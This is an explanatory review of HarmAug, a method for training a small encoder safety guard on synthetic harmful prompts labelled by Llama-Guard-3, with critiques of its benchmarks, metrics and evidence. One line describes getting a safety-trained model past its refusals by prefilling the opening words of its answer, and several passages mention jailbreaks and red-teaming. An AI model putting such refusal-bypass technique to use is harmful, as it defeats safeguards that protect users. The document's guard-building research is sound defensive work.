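# HarmAug: training small safety guard models on synthetic harmful prompts

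## What a safety guard model does and why a small one is wanted

HarmAug is a method for training a small classifier to recognise harmful messages in conversations with a chatbot. A language model writes new examples of harmful requests, a large existing classifier labels them, and the small classifier learns from these labelled examples and an older dataset. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and released a classifier trained with it. This classifier has 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with seven or eight billion in the large classifiers it could replace.

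The nine authors worked at KAIST in South Korea, the company Theori, the Université de Montréal, the Mila AI institute, the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg and the company DeepAuto.ai. Lee and colleagues released the preprint in October 2024 and published the final version at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Guard models and their two tasks

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but this training fails against some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around it. A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a user's prompt or the chat model's reply is harmful. Operators can use it to block harmful prompts before they reach the chat model, harmful replies before they reach the user, or both.

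Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested their seven-billion-parameter guard, also called WildGuard, as a filter for the chat model Tulu 2. They sent the model 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in the style of jailbreaks, and substituted a refusal whenever the guard flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, but this figure is very rough because it represents one prompt in 250. The fall in successful harmful prompts probably overstates the guard's benefit, because the technique that produced the test prompts also produced many of the jailbreaks in its training data.

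Judging a prompt and judging a reply are different tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to separate them, in *Llama Guard*, the paper behind Meta's series of guard models. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. The opposite case is also common, when a user asks for something harmful and the chat model declines. The HarmAug classifier handles both tasks by taking a prompt and a reply as a pair. If the reply is empty, it judges the prompt alone.

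### The case for a small guard

Inan and colleagues saw the small size of earlier moderation tools as a weakness because it limited what those tools could recognise. Large guards built from language models then became the norm, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) still calls them the dominant approach. Lee and colleagues give four practical reasons for returning to smaller models.

HarmAug's first argument for a small guard model is that phones have limited memory. An iPhone 15 or a Pixel 8 Pro has between 6 and 12 gigabytes of working memory, and an app can normally use only a small part of it. At one byte per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter guard needs about 7 gigabytes for its parameters alone, while a 435-million-parameter guard needs less than half a gigabyte. This argument applies only if the chat model also runs on the phone, because a guard for a chat model on a server can run there too.

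Delay matters whether a guard model screens prompts or replies. Screening prompts before the chat model starts adds the guard's running time to every exchange, and screening finished replies adds more.

The other two reasons for wanting a small guard are that it takes less computation to use in red-teaming and to retrain. Before releasing a chat model, developers red-team it by searching for prompts that draw harmful replies. Automated searches need a guard's score for every prompt they try, and Lee and colleagues scored five sampled replies per prompt. After release, the operator has to retrain the guard to catch new jailbreaks as they appear. These two reasons are arguably the stronger ones, because they apply to anyone who runs a chatbot, whether or not the guard runs on a phone.

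### Encoders and generative guards

HarmAug changes the type of model as well as its size. Llama-Guard-3, the eight-billion-parameter Meta guard that supplies HarmAug's labels, and WildGuard are both generative models. They are decoders, the kind of language model used in ordinary chatbots, fine-tuned to write their verdicts as text. A decoder produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. In the original Llama Guard format, the first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and a list of violated categories follows an "unsafe" verdict. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a harmfulness score. WildGuard writes three short answers: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

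Lee and colleagues train DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, which does not generate text. The model processes the whole text in one pass, with every token's representation drawing on the words to its left and right, and a small output layer turns the result into a probability of harm. Lee and colleagues chose it because a yes-or-no judgement does not require a text generator, it did well on general language benchmarks, and it was the largest member of its family below a billion parameters.

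*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) defends encoders on similar grounds, arguing that classifying a text requires reading all of it but generating nothing new. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) adds that a generative guard gets slower as its output gets longer. This is true of a guard that lists categories or explains its verdict, but a guard that gives only a verdict needs just the first token, so it can also finish in a single pass. Most of the encoder's saving must then come from having about a twentieth of the parameters.

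An advantage of Llama Guard's generative design is that the model receives the list of forbidden categories as part of its input, so an operator can change the policy by editing that list. The HarmAug classifier has no such input and applies whatever criteria for harm it learned in training. Encoders can also take categories as input, as GLiGuard does with its label definitions.

Some generative guards write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports experiments in which a small encoder matched one such guard without producing any reasoning. The paper suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning, or that nobody has established that moderation needs it. If the first explanation is right, benchmark scores may be an unreliable basis for choosing a small guard.

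### Distillation and augmentation

Knowledge distillation means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student can learn from hard labels (yes or no) or soft labels (the teacher's probabilities). The two models can have different designs, so a generative guard can train an encoder. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks on chat models, had already used distillation for this kind of classifier. It had GPT-4 judge whether replies were harmful and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the verdicts, repeating the process fifteen times. The resulting model agreed with human labels on about 93% of the validation examples.

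A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes and its teacher's definition of harm. The definition is a concern because automatic judges differ greatly. Jeon and colleagues ran seven judges, including Llama-Guard-3, on about 563,000 prompts with replies. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.23, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. HarmAug uses a single teacher, so its labelling does not average out that teacher's peculiarities.

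Data augmentation means adding artificial examples to a training set. Older methods, such as swapping in synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back, mostly reword existing examples. A language model can write examples on new subjects, but whether they help depends on the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports both outcomes from building OpenAI's moderation system. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the model's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 (in AUPRC, explained below). Adding a much larger, noisy batch, twice the size of the real training set, made the model worse. The team had labelled each text in that batch by what they had asked the language model to write, without checking what it wrote. HarmAug removes this source of error by having the teacher judge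 every generated item.

Safety-trained language models normally refuse to write harmful prompts, so HarmAug gets past the refusal by supplying the opening words of the model's answer.

### The training set and the problem of narrow data

The existing dataset in HarmAug is the training split of WildGuardMix, which Rao and colleagues built for WildGuard. It has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with replies. Language models wrote about 87% of it. GPT-4 wrote direct harmful requests in thirteen categories from lists of narrow topics, along with harmless requests that only look alarming. A second process rewrote many of these as jailbreaks, using tactics from real chat logs. Several chat models then wrote both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt. Only 1,888 items are prompts that real users sent to chatbots, and another 9,491 come from older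 collections that people wrote by hand. GPT-4 also checked the labels of the generated replies. When Rao and colleagues compared 500 of its labels with human votes, the two agreed on 92% of items for prompt harm and 82% for reply harm, so the reply labels are fairly noisy.

Lee and colleagues argue that labelled data of this kind contain too narrow a range of harmful prompts, so a small student model fits their patterns too closely and misses unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompts. Quantity is not the problem, since the counts in the WildGuard paper add up to roughly 35,000 harmful prompts.

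Two earlier experiments give the diagnosis some support. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a small encoder on each of six older toxicity datasets in turn and tested it on real chatbot prompts. The best of the six gave an F1 of 0.516 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same encoder trained on prompts from the chatbot itself reached 0.721. Rao and colleagues removed the 1,888 real-user prompts from WildGuard's training data, about 2% of the total, and its F1 on the same benchmark dropped by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. Both results show how much a classifier gains from training on examples similar to the prompts it will see in use. Neither settles whether prompts written by a language model are similar enough.

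GLiGuard, however, suggests that a small encoder can come close to much larger guards using the existing data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained this model of 0.3 billion parameters on the same WildGuardMix split, adding labels from GPT-4.1 but no new prompts. Its F1 averaged 87.7 out of 100 over five prompt tests, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger guards. Those tests did not include ToxicChat, the benchmark on which the two earlier experiments found the gap, so the narrowness of the existing data may matter mainly for real users' prompts.

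### The four tests

Lee and colleagues evaluate on four public benchmarks. Two pair each prompt with a reply, and the other two always leave the reply empty. The counts here come from Rao and colleagues, who used the same four benchmarks.

| Test | What the guard judges | Source of the texts | Items | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | prompt alone | web pages and model output | 1,680 | 31% |
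| ToxicChat | prompt alone | users of a public chatbot | 2,853 | 13% |
| HarmBench | prompt with reply | chat models under attack | 602 | 45% |
| WildGuardMix test split | prompt with reply | mostly language models | 1,766 | 17% |

The OpenAI Moderation texts are treated as prompts, but most of them may not resemble what a person would type to a chatbot, because Markov and colleagues drew them from generated text and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. ToxicChat is more realistic because Lin and colleagues sampled messages that people sent to the Vicuna chatbot's online demo in March and April 2023. Four researchers did the labelling. Of the 10,166 messages in the full collection, 7.1% are toxic. The share in the table is higher because it covers only the messages that people labelled, after an automatic filter had set aside thousands that looked safe.

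The replies in the HarmBench pairs came from chat models under various attacks, and people labelled the pairs by hand. Three annotators judged each pair in the WildGuardMix test split, and they agreed moderately on whether the reply was harmful (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50). Because the human labels are that uncertain, a difference of about a point between two guards on this test means little. The WildGuardMix split is also the only one of the four test sets whose texts came from the same process as the training data, so it is the least informative about how guards handle unfamiliar prompts.

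The benchmarks also define harm differently. Inan and colleagues point out that each test set has its own list of forbidden categories, so a guard can score lower just because it learned a different policy.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

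which is high only when both are high. All three depend on a threshold, the score above which the guard flags an item.

Suppose a guard gives two harmful items scores of 0.45 and 0.40, and two harmless ones 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | one harmful | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | both harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
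| 0.20 | both harmful, one harmless | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

At the customary threshold of 0.5 the guard catches nothing, and by convention its F1 is zero. Yet it ranks the four items perfectly. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures that ranking. It plots precision against recall as the threshold moves and takes the area underneath:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR,$$

where $P(R)$ is the precision at recall $R$. In the example precision stays at 1 until the guard has found every harmful item, so the area is 1, the best possible value. A guard can therefore lead on AUPRC and trail on F1. An operator who has labelled examples of their own traffic can move the threshold and collect the benefit of a good ranking; one who installs the guard with its default setting gets what the F1 describes.

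The AUPRC of random scoring also varies between tests. It roughly equals the share of harmful items, which is about 0.45 on HarmBench and 0.17 on the WildGuardMix split. The same AUPRC is therefore a bigger achievement on the WildGuardMix split, and an average over the four tests combines results with different baselines.

Neither measure counts the harmless items that a guard correctly lets through. An operator therefore also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the guard flags. If 710 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, close to ToxicChat's overall rate, a guard with precision and recall of 0.8 catches 568 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 142 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. A rate of 10 harmful prompts in 10,000 is closer to what Markov and colleagues saw in sampled user prompts, where 0.04% involved self-harm. At that rate, a guard with the same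 recall and false-positive rate catches 8 harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 150 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 5%.

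## Making the data and training the small model

HarmAug uses five models. Llama-Guard-3 is the teacher, DeBERTa is the student, and three other language models generate the data, one writing harmful prompts and two writing replies to them. An operator needs only DeBERTa to run the deployed guard, but must run the other four before deployment and again whenever retraining needs new data.

### Writing the prompts and replies

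Lee and colleagues generate the prompts with Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter chat model from Google. For each new prompt, they give Gemma a few randomly chosen examples from WildGuardMix and ask for one more that does not copy them. They collect 100,000 prompts this way, and they don't include Gemma's earlier outputs in later requests.

Lee and colleagues' method for getting Gemma past its refusals raised the success rate from 13.0% to 96.8% in a test on 10,000 outputs. An output counted as a success if it matched no common refusal phrase, so some successes may have been harmless.

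Llama-3-8B-Instruct then writes a refusal to each prompt, and a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 adversarial examples writes a harmful reply. A third copy of the prompt gets an empty reply. The prompt should count as harmful on its own, harmless with the refusal and harmful with the harmful reply, so that the student cannot learn to judge a reply from the prompt alone. Lee and colleagues' model card for the released classifier includes a dangerous question that scores 0.9999 alone and 0.0000 when a refusal follows it. Average accuracy falls without the empty replies.

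The paper does not count its synthetic data consistently. In the description of the method, Gemma writes 100,000 prompts and each gets three replies, which makes 300,000 pairs. In the test of data quantity, the synthetic set grows to 100,000 "examples", which could mean prompts or pairs. Prompts are more likely, because the description of the method is explicit. Anyone reproducing the work would need to settle this first, because 300,000 synthetic pairs would be 78% of the combined training set, while 100,000 would be only 54%.

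The synthetic prompts may also unbalance the training data. Gemma's prompts are all meant to be harmful, so nearly all the harmless prompts come from WildGuardMix. If Llama-Guard-3 labels most of the 100,000 synthetic prompts as harmful, they raise the harmful share of the prompt-only examples above two thirds, whereas real traffic is almost entirely harmless. A student trained on that mixture may score innocent prompts too high. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the synthetic prompts the teacher labeled harmful. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) built a 300-million-parameter guard at Apple using a million synthetic prompts, half of which were safe.

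### Labels and loss

Llama-Guard-3 scores every synthetic pair, and a score above 0.5 makes the label "harmful". DeBERTa then trains on the synthetic pairs and WildGuardMix together. Training reduces a loss, which for a single item is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{BCE}}.$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability that the item is harmful, $q$ is the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probability is from the teacher's:

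$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly. The second term, binary cross-entropy, compares the student with the label $c$ stored in the dataset, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$L_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\big[c\log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)\big].$$

The paper prints this term without its minus sign. That must be a misprint, because minimising the term as printed would train the student to give the correct label as little probability as possible.

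Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and use hard labels, so $p$ is always 0 or 1. The divergence then reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the teacher's label. On synthetic pairs, the stored label is also the teacher's, so the two terms of the loss are identical and $\lambda$ has no effect. On WildGuardMix items, the teacher's label and the dataset's own label each get half the weight.

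The two can disagree. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.8 to "harmful", the teacher's verdict is harmful and the dataset's label is harmless. The teacher's half of the loss uses $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and the dataset's half uses $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, so

$$L = 0.5 \times 0.22 + 0.5 \times 1.61 \approx 0.92.$$

The student can lower this loss only by moving its prediction towards 0.5, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69. In effect, a disputed item has a label of 0.5, exactly the default threshold, and the student learns that the case is doubtful.

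With 300,000 synthetic pairs added, the dataset's own labels carry half the weight on 22% of the items and none on the rest. The teacher, Llama-Guard-3, therefore supplies about 89% of the total label weight. HarmAug's data changes the range of prompts but also makes the student much more dependent on the teacher.

Lee and colleagues chose hard labels based on an experiment with temperature, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. Higher temperatures pull the probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature of zero gives hard labels. Average AUPRC was highest at zero, which is slightly surprising because the usual reason for distilling with soft labels is that the teacher's degree of confidence is informative. One possible explanation is that Llama-Guard-3 already scores most prompts of this kind close to 0 or 1. Of the sixteen Gemma prompts that the paper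 prints with the teacher's scores, twelve score 0.98 or more. Softening such scores adds little information and blurs clear cases. Hard labels do lose information about the other prompts, since one that scored 0.65 gets the same label as one that scored 0.99.

DeBERTa goes through the data three times in batches of 256, with a learning rate that starts at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and falls steadily to zero. With 300,000 synthetic pairs, training takes about 4,500 updates.

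### Which generator, how much data, which student

Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with five other prompt writers. The scores are averages over the four tests and three training runs.

| Prompt writer | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain student) | – | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Llama-3.1 base | 8B | 0.735 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 8B | 0.735 | 0.819 |
| Mistral-0.3 Instruct | 7B | 0.734 | 0.821 |
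| Fine-tuned Llama-2 | 7B | 0.739 | 0.821 |
| Phi-3.5 Instruct | 3.8B | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Gemma-1.1 Instruct | 2B | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The fine-tuned Llama-2 has the best F1, but its lead means little because all six generators are within 0.009 of each other and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.004 to 0.016. Gemma's lead in AUPRC is more reliable. It beats the runner-up by 0.014, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. Roughly two thirds of that lead comes from ToxicChat, and the paper doesn't explain why Gemma, the smallest model, would write the most useful prompts for that test. The paper also mentions no separate validation set, so some of the lead may be due to chance in selecting the best of six generators. Someone who used another generator would probably get an AUPRC closer to 0.82.

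The choice also involves trade-offs that don't show in the averages. Prompts from the Llama-3.1 base model gave the best AUPRC of the six on the WildGuardMix test (0.838) but the worst on ToxicChat (0.659, below the plain student's 0.684).

Lee and colleagues varied the synthetic set from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. AUPRC rose with each increase, though by less each time. Ilin and colleagues trained their own guard on up to a million synthetic prompts, with mixed results. The first 100,000 raised AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.44 to 0.67, but with a million it fell back to 0.56. On the OpenAI Moderation test, the million-prompt set did best, but only slightly. More data of the same kind can evidently reduce performance on real users' prompts, so HarmAug's AUPRC may not keep rising past 100,000 examples.

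The paper compares DeBERTa with two older encoders and one small decoder as the student model, all trained on the same augmented data. The "working parameters" exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers and is much larger in some models than in others.

| Student | Working parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 304M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa-large | 303M | 0.704 | 0.816 |
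| BERT-large | 303M | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 358M | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The three encoders are nearly the same size by this measure, so DeBERTa's advantage must come from its design or its pretraining. The evidence against decoders is weaker. Qwen2 does badly on AUPRC, but its F1 is slightly above BERT's, and its results varied more between runs than any other student's. It is also the only decoder in the comparison, and the paper gives only one set of training settings. Ilin and colleagues chose a 300-million-parameter decoder for their guard after it matched a seven-billion-parameter one, but they trained both for up to twenty passes through the data, compared with three in HarmAug.

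### Whether the new prompts are more diverse

Lee and colleagues cite a count of clusters as direct evidence that the synthetic data widen WildGuardMix's narrow range of harmful prompts. They converted each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together, and ran the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. It found 65 clusters in the original prompts and 332 after they added the synthetic ones.

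This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of DBSCAN clusters can rise just from adding prompts. The algorithm starts a cluster wherever enough points lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. Argilla, which makes data tools that include the algorithm, lists two settings for it: how close two points must be to count as neighbours, and how many neighbours make a cluster. If both stay fixed while the number of prompts more than doubles, thinly covered areas fill up, and points that used to be noise become clusters. Redundancy, which a builder wants to avoid, can also raise the number, since DBSCAN may well count forty near-copies of one prompt as a cluster of their own.

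A fairer comparison would remove near-duplicates and then cluster samples of equal size from the old and new data. Even that would not show whether the new prompts resemble what people really type, which may matter more. Ilin and colleagues tested resemblance directly by keeping only the synthetic prompts whose vectors, computed with a HarmAug-trained DeBERTa, lay close to those of real examples of the same class. Compared with training on the unfiltered million prompts, this raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.79. The real examples came from ToxicChat itself, so these gains apply to an operator who already has labelled samples of the traffic the guard will see. For such an operator, the filter looks like the easiest improvement available.

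### Repeated prompts

Lee and colleagues suspect that repetition explains why adding more data helps less and less. Gemma receives different examples each time but not its earlier outputs, so it can repeat the same few ideas. They suggest giving it those outputs too, but leave this to future work.

Two later methods handle the problem in other ways. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), a system from the bank Capital One, has a language model rewrite existing examples. It then measures how similar each new text is to its source and makes the model try again if the two are too similar. This prevents close paraphrase, but the check compares each text only with its own source, so rewrites of different sources can still duplicate each other.

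*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, ICML 2026) plans the variety of its training examples in advance. It trains guards for custom rules, such as a ban on giving health advice. A language model first lists the dimensions along which cases can differ, then many possible values for each. Every new example starts from a randomly drawn value. When Mazza and Levi added more values to draw from, the plan covered more of the test cases and the trained model became more accurate, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. This result links variety to accuracy, which a cluster count cannot do. HarmAug could easily borrow the idea by giving Gemma a topic and a style along with the examples.

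### Wrong labels

Some of the prompts that Gemma writes are not harmful. One of the sixteen printed examples asks for a story about the moral implications of misusing AI-generated avatars, with emphasis on the need for regulation. Llama-Guard-3 gave it a harmfulness score of 0.002. This does little damage in HarmAug because the teacher model labels the prompt harmless, and a harmless prompt on an alarming subject is useful training data.

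In six of the same sixteen examples, Gemma followed the request with a comment that the prompt is harmful or promotes stereotypes. Real users do not add such comments to their messages. A student can learn to rely on the comments instead of the request, and the labels do not fix this. The paper describes no step that removes the comments, so anyone reusing the data should remove them before training.

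The teacher's errors are harder to catch on synthetic pairs, which have no independent label to contradict them, so the student learns from those errors at full weight. On WildGuardMix, the dataset's own label conflicts with a mistaken verdict and pulls the student's prediction back to 0.5.

Both later methods add a check and were also tested without it. In GRAID, a second language model confirms that each rewritten example still belongs to its class. Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained two encoders on two datasets with checked examples, and again with an equal number of unchecked ones. F1 was one to five points lower without the checks, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the label check from that of the similarity check.

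In BARRED, one model argues for the intended label, and two judges must both accept it within two rounds. The generator rewrites rejected examples, and the method discards those that keep failing. Without any checking, accuracy on human-labelled test cases fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy was 0.53, so self-correction did not help. These drops overstate the risk for HarmAug, because BARRED chooses the label first and then generates an example to match, whereas in HarmAug Llama-Guard-3 labels the text that Gemma actually wrote. GPT-5-mini plays both the generator and the judges in BARRED, so the debate will not catch an error that they all share.

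Ilin and colleagues use training loss to find bad labels. Items whose loss is still high late in training are likely to be mislabelled, and a modified loss function separates them into a group that is easy to discard. On the original training data, this raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59 but barely changed AUPRC, which went from 0.44 to 0.43. On WildGuardMix both measures improved. A high loss can also mark a correctly labelled but unusual example, which is the kind HarmAug is meant to add, so a builder should read a sample of the discarded items before trusting the method. The Apple team also used a vote among several language models to drop doubtful labels. That might be simpler to add to HarmAug, with one or two guards from other developers voting alongside Llama-Guard-3.

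Another of their experiments shows the risk of optimising the generator too hard. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for prompts that the classifier got wrong, hoping for difficult examples. Instead, it began to produce safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and vice versa. The classifier judged many of these correctly, but each prompt was labelled according to the request, so the correct judgements counted as errors and earned the generator a reward. AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.78 with examples from a generator that had only ordinary fine-tuning, about the same after one round of reward training, and 0.69 after two. Labelling each prompt with a teacher before computing the reward would prevent this, but the generator would then earn the most for prompts that the teacher mislabels.

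## How accurately the small model detects harm

Lee and colleagues trained the student three times on each version of the data, with different random seeds, and averaged the scores. They also tried two other ways of adding data, EDA and GFN. EDA makes altered copies of existing texts by swapping in synonyms and inserting, moving or deleting words at random. For GFN, the team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to write natural-sounding prompts that Llama-Guard-3 scores as harmful.

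| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.748 | – |
| Student with HarmAug | 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Student with GFN | 435M | 0.728 | 0.805 |
| Plain student | 435M | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student with EDA | 435M | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Llama-Guard-3 (teacher) | 8B | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Aegis-Guard (Nvidia) | 7B | 0.704 | 0.789 |
| HateBERT | 110M | 0.295 | 0.569 |

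The HarmAug student has the second-best F1, behind WildGuard. It has the best AUPRC, but that comparison excludes WildGuard, whose software doesn't output a probability. HateBERT, an older encoder for abusive language, does so badly that a builder can rule out reusing a hate-speech classifier as a guard.

### What the augmentation added

The plain student is the right baseline for judging the synthetic data. F1 was 0.7274 for the plain student and 0.7357 for the HarmAug student, a gain of 0.008. The standard deviation between runs was 0.006 for the plain student and 0.008 for the HarmAug student. With three runs of each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the F1 gain could easily be chance. The AUPRC gain of 0.040 is about seven times the standard deviation and is almost certainly real.

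That gain comes entirely from two of the four tests, as the AUPRC scores show.

| Test | Plain | EDA | GFN | HarmAug | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (prompt alone) | 0.787 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| ToxicChat (prompt alone) | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.482 |
| HarmBench (with reply) | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| WildGuardMix (with reply) | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.813 |

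HarmAug raised the small model's score by 0.092 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.072 on ToxicChat. On the two tests that include replies, the score changed by +0.004 and −0.007, both within the variation between runs. Although two thirds of the synthetic pairs contain a reply, they did not measurably improve the model's judgment of replies. An operator who only wants to screen replies would apparently do just as well with the small model trained without HarmAug.

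Much of the gain is also lost at the default threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI Moderation, AUPRC rose by 0.092 but F1 by only 0.014. The student now ranks those texts almost as well as the teacher does, but its F1 is 0.724 and the teacher's is 0.806, so 0.5 is a poor cut-off for the student on this test. The surplus of harmful prompts in the training data might be the cause, although F1 alone cannot show whether the student flags too much or too little. The threshold is easy to change, since the code on Lee and colleagues' model card returns a probability and the wrapper described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *HarmAug-Guard* lets the operator set the threshold.

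The EDA result complicates the paper's explanation for HarmAug's gain. EDA raised average AUPRC by 0.020, half as much as HarmAug, with gains on the same two tests. It only edits existing texts, so it cannot have widened the range of subjects. About half of HarmAug's AUPRC gain therefore seems achievable without new harmful prompts, though EDA also lowered F1 by 0.014.

HarmAug's advantage over EDA also depends on which model generates the prompts. With the five generators other than Gemma, average AUPRC was between 0.812 and 0.822, compared with 0.816 for EDA. Lee and colleagues state that prompts from a language model beat the other baselines on average, whichever model generated them. This holds for F1, where all six generators beat EDA by at least 0.016, but on AUPRC the Llama-3.1 base model scores slightly below EDA. Unless someone replicates Gemma's result, the F1 results are better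 evidence for using generated prompts instead of word edits.

### New prompts or more prompt-only training

Lee and colleagues also trained a student without the synthetic examples that have an empty reply. Its average AUPRC was 0.763, which is worse than adding no data. The empty-reply examples therefore account for the whole benefit, but unlike the rest of the data, they both contain new prompts and give the student more practice at judging a prompt with no reply.

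More than half of the original dataset, WildGuardMix, consists of prompts alone, so it already provided plenty of practice on them. The counts below assume that each of Gemma's 100,000 prompts yields three training pairs.

| Training data | Prompt-only items | Share of all items | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix alone | 48,783 | 56% | 0.796 |
| WildGuardMix and all synthetic pairs | 148,783 | 38% | 0.836 |
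| The same without synthetic empty replies | 48,783 | 17% | 0.763 |

The student probably did poorly without the empty replies because the remaining 48,783 standalone prompts were diluted by 238,000 items whose label depended on a reply. Each of Gemma's prompts also appeared with a refusal, usually labelled "harmless", and never by itself with the label "harmful", so the student may well have learned to treat a missing reply like a refusal.

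Dilution cannot explain why the full method beats the plain student, since the share of prompt-only items also falls in the full method's data, from 56% to 38%. But the number of prompt-only items triples, and the amount of training rises too. If Lee and colleagues gave every student three passes through its data, the plain student had about 1,000 updates and the HarmAug student about 4,500. Some of the gain could come from longer training alone.

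The paper doesn't test whether the new subjects in Gemma's prompts are needed. A control could replace those prompts with repeated or lightly reworded WildGuardMix prompts, keeping the numbers of prompt-only items and updates the same. If AUPRC still reached about 0.836, the new subjects would be unnecessary. A second useful experiment would add Gemma's prompts with empty replies only. If that worked as well as the full method, a builder could skip the two models that write replies and label a third as many items.

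GFN comes closest to such a control. It also added 100,000 harmful prompts, and the paper's description mentions no replies to them, but average AUPRC rose by only 0.009 and the score on OpenAI Moderation fell slightly. Adding harmful prompts is evidently not enough, so their content must matter to some extent. This evidence is weak, though, because GPT-2 started from an older list of harmful requests and then learned to write prompts that Llama-Guard-3 scored highly, so its prompts may be unusually repetitive.

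### Whether the student beats its teacher

On average, the 435-million-parameter student distilled without HarmAug beats its teacher on both measures, and its AUPRC of 0.796 is higher than that of every large guard with a score. These results don't fit the reason Lee and colleagues give for the augmentation, which is that small models distilled without it tend to do worse than large ones.

This result comes from ToxicChat, where the teacher's AUPRC is 0.482, far below the plain student's 0.684 and the HarmAug student's 0.755. Over the other three tests, the plain student averages 0.834, the HarmAug student 0.863 and the teacher 0.867. The stated motive is sound on those tests, because the plain student trails its teacher. Augmentation closes nearly all of the gap, mostly by raising the score on OpenAI Moderation.

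A second paper also found the teacher weak on ToxicChat. Lee and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.486, and *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on guards that reason before giving a verdict, reports 0.531 for the same model. The student may have overtaken the teacher because of the few prompts from real users in WildGuardMix. Those prompts made a large difference to WildGuard's own ToxicChat score in the WildGuard paper.

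WildGuard, which was trained on the same dataset, has a higher F1 than the HarmAug student on three of the four tests. On the fourth, the WildGuardMix split, the student leads by 0.007, which is too little to be meaningful given how often the human annotators disagreed.

The paper's figures for the teacher are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues claim that the student has the highest AUPRC of any model on both OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. This is correct for ToxicChat, but in the main table Llama-Guard-3 (0.887) and Llama-Guard-2 (0.882) both beat the student (0.879) on OpenAI Moderation. The OpenAI Moderation claim holds only with the appendix's figures, which give the teacher different scores. The teacher's F1 on WildGuardMix also differs between the main table (0.685) and the cost comparison (0.700). This 0.015 difference is nearly twice the average F1 gain from augmentation, so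 small leads over the teacher are not very reliable.

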